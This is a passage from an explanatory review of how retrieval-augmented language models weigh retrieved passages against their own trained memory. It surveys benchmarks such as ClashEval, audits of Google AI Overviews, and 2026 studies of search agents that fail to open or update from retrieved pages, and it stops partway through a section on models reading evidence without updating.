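# Retrieved Evidence and Model Memory: When Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Trust Their Sources, and How That Trust Is Controlled

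## What does it mean for a model to use retrieved evidence faithfully?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search step adds relevant text to a language model's input before the model answers a question. Search engines use RAG to write summaries above their results, and companies use it to answer questions from their own files. The model can draw on both the retrieved text and what it learned in training. Either can be wrong, and much of the research on RAG is about which one the model follows when they differ.

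In May 2024, just after Google opened AI Overviews, its generated search summaries, to everyone in the United States, one overview suggested adding about an eighth of a cup of non-toxic glue to pizza sauce so that the cheese would stick. Fortune (2024) traced the advice to an apparent joke that a Reddit user had posted 11 years earlier. Another overview answered a question about how many rocks a person should eat. Google wrote in *AI Overviews*, its post explaining the errors, that almost nobody had asked about eating rocks before, that a satirical article was one of the only pages on the subject, and that the overview had "faithfully linked" to a site that republished it.

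The pizza answer was faithful to the page that the search had found, but it was false. *Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham and Tran, 2026) claims that the model already had the better answer in memory. This is very likely, but only an answer from the same model without the search results could settle it. The fixes Google listed changed which queries trigger an overview and which pages can be used for one, but not how the model weighs a page against what it learned in training.

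### How the method works

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, gave the method its name. They first cut a copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words and stored each one as a vector, a list of numbers that stands for its content. From there the system ran as follows:

1. A user's question (the query) arrives, and a small network turns it into a vector as well.
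2. The retriever finds the five or ten passages whose vectors best match the question's.
3. The system joins each passage to the question and puts the result in the model's input.
4. The model, here a 400-million-parameter network called BART, generates an answer.

Since several passages come back, the system has to combine them. In one of the paper's two versions, the probability of an answer $y$ to a question $x$ is a weighted sum over the retrieved passages $z$:

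$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z \,\in\, \text{top-}k} p(z \mid x)\; p(y \mid x, z)$$

The first factor is the retriever's weight for the passage, and the second is the probability that the model gives the answer after reading it. The formula has no term for whether the passage is true, so a joke about glue and cheese can get a high weight when the question is about cheese. Lewis and colleagues warned that Wikipedia, or any other outside source, would probably never be entirely factual. Many later systems drop the sum and let the model read all the retrieved passages at once. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (Singh, Yu and colleagues, 2026), for example, places the top five passages before the question.

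Researchers added a search step because a model's memory is awkward to work with. Memory here means what the model learned in training and can state without any passage. It is also called parametric knowledge, because it is stored in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Lewis and colleagues noted that this memory is hard to revise or extend, that it offers little insight into where an answer came from, and that models relying on it sometimes make things up. A person can read and edit a collection of passages. Adding search also raised scores. On Natural Questions, a standard set of search questions, their system got 44.5% exactly right. A closed-book model answers with no passage and no search, and the best one in their comparison, which had 11 billion parameters, got 36.6%.

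Their most telling test used 82 world leaders' posts that changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018. They asked the system who held each post, giving it a Wikipedia copy from one date or the other. With the matching copy, it named the right person about 70% of the time for both years. With the 2018 copy it named only 12% of the 2016 leaders correctly, and with the 2016 copy only 4% of the 2018 leaders. So newer text updates the system's answers without retraining, and older text reverts them just as effectively.

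Models still draw on memory when they have passages to read. On Natural Questions, the system correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the answer. Retrieval can also help with material a model has already been trained on. Singh and colleagues trained models of up to 3 billion parameters, small by current standards, and let them search either new text or their own training data. Searching the training data gave 72–92% of the benefit of searching new text, measured by the probability the models assigned to the right answer. At least at that scale, much of the benefit of retrieval is easier access to information from the model's training data.

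### Faithful answers and correct answers

A knowledge conflict arises when a retrieved passage and the model's memory, or two passages, support different answers. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) credits Longpre and colleagues with formalising the conflict between passage and memory in 2021. It also lists conflicts within memory, where a model answers the same question differently after a rewording. According to the survey *Conflicts in Texts* (2025), conflicts often arise because facts have changed since the model was trained. Two standards for judging an answer are necessary because a conflict alone does not show which source is right.

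An answer is correct if it matches the facts, whatever its source. It is faithful if it follows from the retrieved passage and the model produced it from that passage, whether or not the passage is true. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, set three conditions for a faithful citation: the document was retrieved, it supports the statement, and it had a causal effect on the statement. In their example, a model asked for the capital of Germany answers "Berlin" and cites a page containing that fact. The citation is faithful if the model took the answer from the page, but not if it produced the answer from training and then attached a page that agrees, even though the output is identical. They call the latter post-rationalization. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, estimate that it occurs in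 roughly one citation in seven on Wikipedia-based questions.

Many papers use "faithfulness" for the support condition alone, since it is much easier to check. Correct answers often fail even this weaker test. The AI company Oumi ran factual questions through Google's AI Overviews in early 2026 and analysed 1,609 of the results. Webb (2026), in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, reports that 91% contained the correct answer. Only 39% were both correct and fully supported by the text they cited, while 52% were correct but included at least one unsupported claim. Google objected that the question set contained errors and did not resemble real searches.

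In a larger audit, *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) collected overviews for trending searches and checked 98,020 claims against the cited pages. They found 11.0% of claims unsupported, compared with about a third in Oumi's audit. Part of the gap probably arises because Oumi checked only the exact fragments that Google's links pointed to, while Xu and colleagues collected whole pages. The two audits also used different questions. Xu and colleagues found that how accurately overviews reflected their sources was largely independent of the sources' quality, so better pages alone would not fix unsupported claims.

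An answer can be false even when it links to good sources. *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), a New York Times article carried by the Miami Herald, describes an overview that linked to the Classical Music Hall of Fame's website, which listed Yo-Yo Ma as an inductee, but stated that there was no record of his induction.

### Four possible cases

Someone who holds the answer key can sort every question by whether the passage is right and whether the model's closed-book answer is right.

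| Passage | Memory | An answer taken from the passage is | An answer taken from memory is | An ideal reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | faithful and correct | correct, not faithful | gives the answer both sources support |
| Right | Wrong | faithful and correct | neither | follows the passage |
| Wrong | Right | faithful, not correct | correct, not faithful | keeps the remembered answer |
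| Wrong | Wrong | faithful, not correct | neither | abstains |

Under-reliance is when a model keeps a wrong remembered answer even though a correct passage is available. Over-reliance is when it adopts a wrong passage even though its closed-book answer was right, and the glue advice is almost certainly an example.

When both sources are wrong, the best response is to abstain, either by declining to answer or by reporting that the evidence does not settle the question. The New York Times article describes a likely example. Thomas Germain, a BBC podcast host, published a blog post about a hot-dog-eating championship he had invented and named himself the winner. A day later, Google's search listed him first among hot-dog-eating technology journalists. No model could have had a correct memory of that contest to check the post against.

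This last case also limits how much a model can gain by carefully weighing passages against its memory. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Not to Trust?*, point out that a wrong passage cannot help a model with a question it could not answer anyway, so accuracy on wrong passages cannot exceed closed-book accuracy. If each question appears once with a right passage and once with a wrong one, a model that is 60% accurate closed-book can reach at most (100% + 60%) / 2 = 80%. In the remaining 20% of cases, the passage is wrong and the model does not know the answer, so it can only answer incorrectly or decline to answer.

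The model has no answer key, so it must decide under uncertainty whether to answer. Pham and Tran give a simple rule. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and abstaining scores 0. An answer with probability $q$ of being right has an expected score of $q - (1 - q) = 2q - 1$, so the model should answer only if $q$ is above one half. The threshold rises with the penalty for a wrong answer. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, as might be sensible for a drug dose, the model should abstain when $q$ is below 75%.

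### Measuring the two errors

Over-reliance and under-reliance each have a standard error rate, which Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, define as conditional probabilities:

$$\text{context bias} = \Pr[\text{answer wrong} \mid \text{passage wrong, memory right}]$$

$$\text{prior bias} = \Pr[\text{answer wrong} \mid \text{passage right, memory wrong}]$$

("Prior" is their word for the closed-book answer.) Take an invented set of 100 questions. Both sources are right on 40, only the passage is right on 30, only memory is right on 20, and both are wrong on 10. A model answers all of the first 40 correctly. Of the 30 questions where only the passage is right it gets 6 wrong, so its prior bias is 6/30, or 20%. Of the 20 where only memory is right it gets 12 wrong, so its context bias is 12/20, or 60%. Here is how it compares with two models that make no judgement at all:

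| Model | Context bias | Prior bias | Correct answers out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model above | 60% | 20% | 72 |
| Always copies the passage | 100% | 0% | 70 |
| Never uses the passage | 0% | 100% | 60 |

The copier scores perfectly on prior bias, and the model that ignores every passage scores perfectly on context bias. Wu and colleagues therefore included both kinds of question in their test, where some leading models of 2024 replaced a correct answer with a wrong one from the passage more than 60% of the time. Total accuracy is a poor substitute for the two rates, since the copier comes within two questions of the first model even though it fails every question where only the passage is wrong.

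The formulas for the two bias rates count an answer that matches neither source as an error like any other, so a high context bias does not necessarily mean that the model copied the passage each time. The formulas also do not clearly account for abstention. If a scorer does not count refusals as wrong, a model that refuses every question gets 0% on both rates. *Orbit AI* (2026), an evaluation of question answering over company documents, scores correctness and faithfulness separately, so a response that admits to missing evidence can count as faithful but incorrect if the question was answerable. A comparison of models on the two biases should also consider how many questions each model answered.

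### Should the passage always win?

The table's advice to keep a correct memory when the retrieved passage is wrong assumes that the user wants the truth about the world. Some people who build these systems do not accept that as the goal.

For some uses, the model should always follow the retrieved passage. An employee who asks about parental leave wants the terms in the company's own policy, and what the model learned about other employers is irrelevant. When facts have changed since training, the model's memory is more likely to be wrong than the document. If the model follows the document, its owner can also fix a bad answer by correcting the document. The weakness of this approach is that an outdated document can lead to wrong answers, as the 4% score with the old Wikipedia copy shows.

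Others want the model to weigh the passage. Under what Huang and colleagues call situated faithfulness, the model should trust a passage more or less according to how convincing it is and how confident the model is in its own answer. They argue that retrieved text contains honest mistakes, deliberate disinformation and outdated pages, and that a model that already has the right answer should not abandon it because of them. This works only if the model's confidence is a reliable guide to whether its answer is right, but *Task Matters* (2025) cites earlier work in which stronger models were more confident in their own wrong memories than in the passage.

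In *When Context Misleads*, Jin, Yang and Chen (2026) let the user's instructions determine how the model treats a retrieved passage. In "strict" mode the model answers from the passage, and in "truth" mode it treats the passage as possibly misleading. Pham and Tran argue that no rule fixed in advance can suit every use.

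## When do models repeat a retrieved passage that is wrong?

Language models are most likely to repeat a false passage when the error is plausible and they were not very confident of their own answer. Their response also depends heavily on whether other passages support the answer they remember. To measure this, researchers ask a model a question without any passages, keep the question if the model answers correctly, and then ask it again with a passage that gives a wrong answer. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026) calls a switch to the passage's answer "context compliance".

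### ClashEval

The context and prior bias rates defined earlier come from ClashEval, a 2024 benchmark. To build it, Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o write 1,294 questions from real pages in six domains: drug doses, news, Olympic records, dates, names and places. They kept the text that answered each question and made several copies of it with errors ranging from slight to absurd.

| Type of answer | How they changed it | Example |
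|---|---|---|
| Doses, records, news figures | multiplied by ten factors between 0.1 and 10 | 10 mg becomes 12 mg or 100 mg |
| Years | moved by up to 100 years, in steps of 20 | 1900 becomes 1880 or 1800 |
| Names | slight, significant or comical change | Bob Green becomes Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface |
| Places | slight, significant or comical change | Miami becomes Fort Lauderdale, Marisole or Miameme |

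Six models then answered the questions with and without a passage. The prompt followed templates from two widely used RAG software libraries, so it resembles what many developers would use by default. These are the results for questions where the model's closed-book answer was right and the passage was wrong:

| Model | Gave the passage's answer | Kept the remembered answer | Gave some other answer |
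|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 58.5% | 10.2% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 43.6% | 16.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 38.8% | 12.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 52.9% | 20.8% | 26.3% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 32.7% | 6.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 23.7% | 13.7% |

Only GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 overrode correct knowledge at the rate of "over 60%" that the paper's abstract gives for models in general. Claude Opus did so about half as often. GPT-4o led a popular chatbot leaderboard at the time, so general ability was a poor guide to this weakness. The ranking changes if any wrong answer counts as a failure, as in the formula for context bias. By that measure, Llama 3 was the worst of the six at 79.2%, because it often gave an answer that came from neither the retrieved passage nor its own memory.

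The opposite error was rare. When only the passage was right, the models kept their wrong remembered answer 4–7% of the time.

The paper also gives a second, lower set of bias figures. Its text puts Claude Opus's context bias at 15.7%, half the 31.3% in the table above, and the lower figures are also half the higher ones for the other five models and for both kinds of bias. The two sets almost certainly use different denominators. The lower figures fit shares of all the conflict questions, with equal weight given to questions where only the model's memory was right and questions where only the passage was right. Claude Opus's reported accuracy of 74.3% fits this weighting too, since it is the average of 58.5% (right memories kept) and 90.1% (right passages followed). Context bias is a conditional rate, so 31.3% is the figure to compare with other studies.

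### Plausible errors and unsure models

The further a false answer was from the truth, the less often the models adopted it. Models that did better on the benchmark overall also began rejecting false answers at smaller errors. For an error of the same size, Claude Opus adopted the false answer 30% less often than GPT-4o. Models are therefore more likely to repeat a drug dose that is 20% too high than an absurd name such as Blob Lawnface, and a reader is also unlikely to catch the wrong dose.

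Models also adopt the passage's answer less often when they are more confident in their own. A language model gives a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) it writes, and Wu and colleagues measured confidence by averaging these probabilities over the closed-book answer. They could do this only for GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, which make the probabilities available. For each 10-point rise in confidence, adoption fell by 1 to 4.5 percentage points, depending on the domain (slopes of −0.1 to −0.45). In some domains, therefore, high confidence offers little protection against a wrong passage.

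Wu and colleagues used this pattern to build a simple correction. The model answers twice, once with the passage and once without it (closed-book), and the system keeps the answer with the higher average token probability. But answers given with a passage nearly always have very high probabilities, so a better version compares each answer's percentile among answers of the same kind. For example, a closed-book answer with a probability of 80% might rank near the top of all closed-book answers, while a passage-based answer at 95% might rank in the bottom half of its group. The system would then keep the closed-book answer.

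With the percentile version, GPT-4o's accuracy on the conflict questions rose from 61.5% to 75.4%. Replacing answers at random, with the same increase in prior bias, gave an accuracy of only 57.5%. When the results are converted to conditional rates, GPT-4o's rate of adopting wrong passages fell from about 61% to 21%, but its rate of keeping wrong memories rose from 4% to 17%. Llama 3's rate of keeping wrong memories rose from 4% to 38%.

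Whether the correction reduces errors overall depends on how often the search step finds something false. It prevents about 39 adopted errors per 100 questions where only memory is right, and adds about 13 errors per 100 questions where only the passage is right. It therefore causes more errors than it prevents once the second kind of question is more than about three times as common as the first. ClashEval weights the two kinds equally, but people mostly add retrieval because the passages are right more often than the model is. With correct passages, GPT-4o's accuracy across ClashEval was 94.1%, against 46.7% closed-book. In a system with a good search engine, the correction could easily do more harm than good, and it also requires running the model twice.

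### When some passages agree with the model

ClashEval's main test used a single passage, but a search usually returns several. When Wu and colleagues added four related documents, GPT-4o adopted the false answer 38% of the time, down from 58%, and Claude Opus did so 24% of the time, down from 29%. With the extra documents, Claude Opus also took the right answer from a correct passage less often, 78% of the time compared with 90% when it had only one document.

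Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, varied the mix of passages more systematically. They tested eight models in four steps:

1. The model answers a question closed-book and writes a short background text in support.
2. ChatGPT writes a passage that argues for a different answer.
3. A separate model checks that each text really supports its answer.
4. The first model answers again with its own background text as evidence. If its answer changes, the researchers drop the question, since the memory was not firm.

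Earlier studies mostly made false passages by swapping one name for another, and found that models tended to ignore them. Xie and colleagues got the same result with this method. One of their altered passages stated that London, "USA's capital, has the Washington Monument", and ChatGPT still answered Washington, D.C. The swap is easy to detect because the rest of the sentence still describes Washington, D.C. But when the false passage was coherent throughout, the models usually accepted it.

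The results were different when some of the passages supported the model's memory. The table shows how often three of the models kept their remembered answer on PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works, excluding cases where the model answered "uncertain".

| Passages for the remembered answer | Passages against it | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3.7% | 8.9% | 3.0% |
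| 1 | 2 | 30.0% | 50.3% | 21.6% |
| 1 | 1 | 43.0% | 65.4% | 58.4% |
| 2 | 2 | 63.3% | 75.4% | 62.9% |
| 2 | 1 | 86.2% | 91.0% | 72.9% |
| 2 | 0 | 99.8% | 99.8% | 96.0% |

The models generally gave the answer that most passages supported, but a single passage supporting a model's own answer had a large effect. GPT-4 kept its answer half the time even when the passages were two to one against it. Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias, and *Tug-of-War between Knowledge* (2024) reports both the majority effect and the bias in a separate set of experiments.

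Favoring the passage that agrees with memory may not be a "bias". When a model remembers an answer and is given one passage supporting it and one contradicting it, it arguably has two pieces of evidence against one. That reasoning fails if the memory and the supporting passage both come from the same web page, which a model usually cannot check. The test with one passage on each side may also exaggerate the effect, because the model had written the supporting passage itself.

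Some of the switches were corrections, so these percentages are also not error rates. Xie and colleagues kept questions that the models had answered wrongly from memory, and GPT-4 got only about half of PopQA right that way. In one case, a model answered from memory that Martin Ransohoff produced the film *The Cardinal*, and the opposing passage correctly named Otto Preminger.

For some models, the order of the passages mattered more than their content. Llama 2 7B kept its remembered answer 33% of the time when the passage supporting that answer came first and 83% when it came last. GPT-4's rate hardly changed (61% and 63%).

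### Results for newer models

Most of the models above are now old. Four studies from 2026 tested more recent ones, although one of them still relied on GPT-4o.

The lowest rates come from a study that planted no errors at all. Astaraki, Arshi Saloot and colleagues (2026), in *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence*, gave 11 models chemistry questions that take up to four steps of lookup, and let each model search a collection of papers and reference pages up to five times. Their Parametric Suppression Rate is the share of correct closed-book answers that become wrong once the model searches:

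$$\text{PSR} = \frac{\text{questions right closed-book but wrong with search}}{\text{questions right closed-book}}$$

The rate averaged 6.7%, ranging from 2.7% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 14.1% for Mistral Large, a model from early 2024. The average model would answer roughly 370 of 1,000 such questions correctly closed-book. With search, it would get about 25 of those wrong but correctly answer more than 450 that it had missed. Not all of the 25 would involve a misleading passage, since the rate also counts searches that strayed from the question and closed-book answers that were lucky guesses.

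*IRB* (Do, Taleka and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 1,000 questions generated from recent Wikipedia articles. The models answered from the web pages that those articles cite. For some questions, the search did not find all the pages a model needed, but the model could answer correctly closed-book. Reasoning models (GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-R1), which write out intermediate steps before answering, still got 82–90% of these questions right. The other models (GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 3.3 70B) got 68–78% right.

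That is decent evidence that reasoning models are better at disregarding irrelevant text, but not that they are better at disregarding false text, because the passages in these cases were mostly irrelevant and did not support a wrong answer. Some probably contained the right answer, because the models scored 40–54% on questions where both their memory and the search had supposedly failed. The samples are also small. GPT-4.1 mini could answer only about 87 of the 800 ordinary questions closed-book (the other 200 questions rested on false premises), and its score is based only on those of the 87 where the search failed. The prompt also encouraged models to admit when they did not know, so some of the lost answers were abstentions.

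*Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (Yigit-Sert, 2026) tested models on 100 questions about common misconceptions, with three passages per question, of which zero, one, two or all three were planted false passages. GPT-4o answered 74 of the questions correctly closed-book. It lost 42 of those correct answers (56.8%) when all three passages were false, but it also lost 28 (37.8%) when all three came from a Wikipedia search whose query included the correct answer. It lost 31 with one false passage and 34 with two. Llama 3.1 8B lost 41.7% of its correct closed-book answers with no false passages and 58.3% with two, and a third false passage made no real difference.

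False passages probably caused more than 14 of GPT-4o's wrong answers, although the difference from its high baseline was only 14. Yigit-Sert also scored the wording of each wrong answer from 0 (hedged) to 2 (assertive), and GPT-4o's wrong answers averaged 1.6 points higher with three false passages than with clean ones. Since the scale stops at 2, its wrong answers with clean passages must have averaged below 0.4. GPT-4o's wrong answers therefore seem to have been mainly hedges when the passages were clean and confident errors when they were false. In one of Yigit-Sert's examples, a model answered that the human brain has 86 billion neurons when working closed-book, but 97 billion when given false passages. The example does not specify which of the two models answered.

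The most recent models did not do clearly better against convincing errors. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They selected 86 exam-style questions in health, economics and psychology that every model answered correctly at least 80% of the time. For each question, a language model wrote an encyclopedia-style article, with references, supporting a plausible wrong option. Taken together, the five models chose the article's answer more often than not. The models did the same on an older set of false passages, but not on FaithEval, a benchmark whose passages contradict common sense. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 kept their own answers most often.

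Only about a third of the responses told the user that the article conflicted with the model's memory. Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek mentioned the conflict noticeably more often in their reasoning, which many chat products hide, than in their explanations to the user.

Luo and colleagues also embedded the false documents in everyday requests. In one, the user asks for help updating an emergency department's trauma protocol. The document recommends draining the chest cavity in a stabbing case where the right step is to drain fluid from around the heart. Across these requests, models flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones.

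| Study | Newest models tested | What the model read | Correct closed-book answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astaraki and colleagues | GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro | ordinary search results | 3–14% |
| Do and colleagues | GPT-5, gpt-oss-120b | results that missed a needed page | 10–18% with reasoning, 22–32% without |
| Yigit-Sert | GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B | three false passages | 56–57% |
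| Luo and colleagues | GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5 | one convincing false article | more than half, except on FaithEval |

The problem is probably shrinking for irrelevant or absurd passages, where reasoning seems to help, but there is little sign of improvement for plausible false ones. None of these studies gave the same false passages to several generations of models, so the rows of the table do not form a trend, and Luo and colleagues deliberately chose wrong answers that are easy to mistake for the truth. Still, models from 2026 followed a false article most of the time on questions they could already answer, so they have not largely solved the problem.

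### Are these tests fair?

Because the errors are planted, these rates don't show how often models err in everyday use. Wu and colleagues warn against reading them that way because ClashEval contains far more errors than normal search results. If one in 50 of the questions that a model can answer comes with a false passage, and the model adopts 60% of those, it loses 1.2% of its correct answers. That would be well within the losses that Astaraki and colleagues found with ordinary search. But the risk is higher than average for someone whose question happens to attract false pages, or whom an attacker has targeted.

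A more serious objection is that a model that repeats an error may just be following instructions to rely on the passage. This applies to some of the work above. Xie and colleagues instructed models to answer from the evidence provided, and in Luo and colleagues' requests, users asked for help with a document rather than a fact-check, though a model can do as asked and still point out an error.

Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4 two alternatives to their standard prompt. A "strict" prompt told the model to follow the passage literally, and a "loose" one encouraged it to use reasonable judgement. With the loose prompt, GPT-4 followed the passage less often, and its use of the passage fell more steeply as its confidence in its own answer rose. So part of the reliance on passages that these studies measure comes from the prompt's instructions, and a developer can reduce it by changing a few words.

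Instructions to use the passage do not fully explain why models repeat false ones. Xie and colleagues' models had the same instruction when they ignored the passage about London as when they accepted coherent ones, so the quality of the passage also mattered. The 60.8% for GPT-4o also came from the standard prompt, not the strict one. Yigit-Sert's prompt included the line "If passages conflict, choose the most reliable information." GPT-4o lost only six more answers with two false passages and one true one than with three clean passages, so the line may have helped. It could not help when all three passages were false, because they did not conflict with each other and nothing in the prompt asked the model to check them against its memory.

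A loose prompt, which gives the model more freedom to reject false passages, may also lead it to reject true ones. Wu and colleagues compared how often GPT-4 followed the passage under each prompt, but not how often its final answer was right.

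## When do models ignore a retrieved passage that is right?

Current models seldom keep a wrong answer from memory once they have a correct passage. Many of their failures happen earlier, when the model never searches, or searches but doesn't open the page that has the answer.

The first studies gave a different impression. In 2021 Longpre and colleagues took passages that answered a question and swapped the answer for another of the same type, such as one person's name for another's. *Investigating Context Faithfulness in Large Language Models* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes the resulting test set as 4,685 altered examples covering people, dates, numbers, organisations and places. Models of that time often repeated the answer they had memorised. But the swap makes the passage false, so a model that ignored it was unfaithful to the passage and quite possibly correct. The test measures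 how strongly a model sticks to a memorised answer, but gives little evidence of how often doing so makes the model wrong.

Later models follow passages far more readily, and on ClashEval they kept a wrong remembered answer only 4–7% of the time. Some of the change since 2021 is probably due to different tests, because ChatGPT also ignored crude name swaps in Xie and colleagues' experiments.

### Not searching

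Chatbots with web search do not search for every question. Searching costs money and slows the reply, so an automated system determines when to search, and companies do not disclose how.

On 3 January 2026, US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. A few hours later, the magazine WIRED asked the free default versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about it, according to Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*. It also asked Perplexity, an AI search service. ChatGPT answered "That didn't happen", and Perplexity suggested that the user had seen misinformation. Claude and Gemini got it right, as Marcus notes in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*.

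WIRED attributed the errors to the models' training cutoffs, which was September 2024 for the version of ChatGPT it used. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University disagreed in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). Its staff asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, and this time it searched and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the Tow Center concluded that the system was inconsistent about when to search. That is probably right, but the evidence is one question about one event, and OpenAI could have adjusted the system in between. Perplexity's spokesperson told WIRED that Perplexity's error occurred because the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and used less computing on it.

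*Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) cites a study by Kale in which four models failed to search on 6.1–12.5% of the questions that needed it. Walters and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Luna with its own search tool, and it searched in all 1,747 episodes. Their prompts began with the current date, which may have made it more likely to search. Self-checking methods, covered in a later section, try to improve how models decide whether to search.

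### Searching without reading

A search usually returns titles, links and snippets (short extracts), and the model has to open a page to see the rest. Walters and colleagues tested how often models open the page and what happens when they don't.

They collected 225 facts that changed after 16 February 2026, the latest reported training cutoff among their models. The facts concern drug labels (62), company finances (52), athletes' clubs (47), deaths (43), senior executives (13) and whether chemicals are classified as carcinogenic (8). Each has an outdated value and a current one. The models could not have memorized the current values, but some changes were guessable, and Luna answered 23.3% of open questions correctly without a retrieved passage.

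Luna, the lightest of three GPT-5.6 models, first answered with OpenAI's web search. Walters and colleagues then gave Luna and six open-weight configurations the same frozen list of ten search results for each of 223 facts. One of the ten always led to a page with the current value. The researchers added that page when it had not ranked in the top ten.

The table shows accuracy, excluding abstentions, on open questions and claim checks. An open question asks, for example, which club Bernardo Silva plays for. A claim check asks whether a statement containing either the old value or the new one is accurate. The last column covers all of the study's prompt types.

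| Configuration | Open questions right | Claim checks right | Searches with no page opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna, own search | 93.5% | 97.5% | 53.6% |
| Luna, frozen results | 91.8% | 89.6% | 9.9% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 94.4% | 93.8% | 13.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92.4% | 93.1% | 2.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 95.4% | 92.4% | 7.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 92.0% | 77.2% | 64.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B, reasoning on | 89.6% | 77.5% | 56.5% |
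| Qwen3 8B | 85.8% | 85.4% | 76.0% |

Even the weakest configuration answered 85.8% of the open questions correctly, so most changes reach the user. The configurations differ mainly on claim checks. With frozen results, the three that usually opened no page scored 77–85%, and the other four scored 90–94%. When a claim already states the old value, a model is probably more likely to stop at a snippet that agrees with it.

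However, snippets can be enough. When Luna used its own search, it opened no page in more than half of its episodes and still judged 97.5% of claims correctly. OpenAI's search returned an average of 23 results at a time, compared with ten in the frozen lists.

In one of Luna's failures, the prompt gave the date as 8 August 2026 and asked whether Alex Chriss was PayPal's CEO. Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March. Luna ran one search, restricted to PayPal's website and with Chriss's name in the query, and got 18 results. It opened none of them, answered that Chriss was CEO, and cited an outdated article on the site.

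Across the seven frozen configurations, 6.4% of snippet-only answers (87 of 1,366) were stale, meaning they gave the old value, compared with 1.3% (8 of 632) when the model opened a page and cited it. The difference doesn't prove that opening the page prevents the error, since weaker models such as Qwen3 8B contributed many of the snippet-only answers. Sports facts also account for much of the gap. Among the open-weight models, 20.2% of snippet-only answers about sports were stale, compared with one of 48 when the model cited a page it had opened.

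The sports snippets were often out of date. For 72% of the sports facts, at least one snippet in the list contained the current club, and for 70% at least one contained the old club. A model that gives the old club may therefore have copied it from a snippet, which would be over-reliance on an outdated source when a better one was available.

A further experiment helps to separate the two explanations. Walters and colleagues took 50 athletes who had changed clubs and asked three models whether each still played for the old one. These are the numbers of times the models wrongly agreed:

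| What the model had | Gemma 4 31B | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence | 25 of 50 | 5 of 30 | 1 of 50 |
| Ten search results | 14 of 50 | 11 of 47 | 16 of 49 |
| The athlete's current Wikipedia page in the prompt | 0 of 50 | 1 of 50 | 8 of 49 |

Gemma seems to have relied on a remembered answer, which the right page corrected. It opened no page in any of its 14 failures with search results, and it made no errors when the page was in the prompt. Qwen was probably misled by the search results themselves, since it agreed with the old club only once without evidence but 16 times with search results. Its count without evidence may be low because models could also answer that they were unable to verify a claim. Putting the page in the prompt also removed the competing results, so the experiment doesn't show that reading the page made the difference by itself.

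Models usually cited pages that contradicted their outdated answers. When they answered an open question with sources and gave the old value, 27 of the 33 citations for that value led to a page that stated something else. When they gave the current value, only 6 of 694 citations did. A user who followed the link from an outdated answer would often discover the error.

The same problem affects search agents, which run many searches for one difficult question. In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, Liu, Zhu and their colleagues (2026) ran six open-weight agents on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of 830 multi-step questions with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. The agents ran a median of 14 to 33 searches per question but opened a median of only one to three pages. In 36–52% of their failures, depending on the agent, a document sufficient to derive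 the answer had appeared in the search results, though some of these runs ended without any answer. The other failures, a majority for five of the six agents, happened because the search never found such a document.

Ranking the right page higher or showing more results does not necessarily help. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) placed a page containing the answer first in the results, and two agents often left it unopened. When the researchers put the decisive passage in the prompt, Qwen3.5 scored 51.0 percentage points higher than with an unhelpful passage, and Nemotron scored 22.4 points higher, though that test had only about 25 questions per agent. In a larger comparison, with 100 questions per agent, agents found 8.6 percentage points more of the documents containing the answer when each search showed 20 results instead of five, but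 their accuracy rose by only 0.5 points (95% interval −5.0 to 6.0).

### Reading without updating

*When Facts Change* (Wallat, Nejdl and Sikdar, 2026) tested what models do when they are certain to read the evidence. It drew on Wikidata, a public database, for 2,380 facts that changed in 2025, and asked models about them with and without a short true passage in the prompt. The prompt asked each model to evaluate the passage critically and decide whether to answer from it or from memory. A second prompt gave the current date and the model's training cutoff, and asked the model to consider whether the answer was likely to change over time. The last column below shows the effect of this second prompt.

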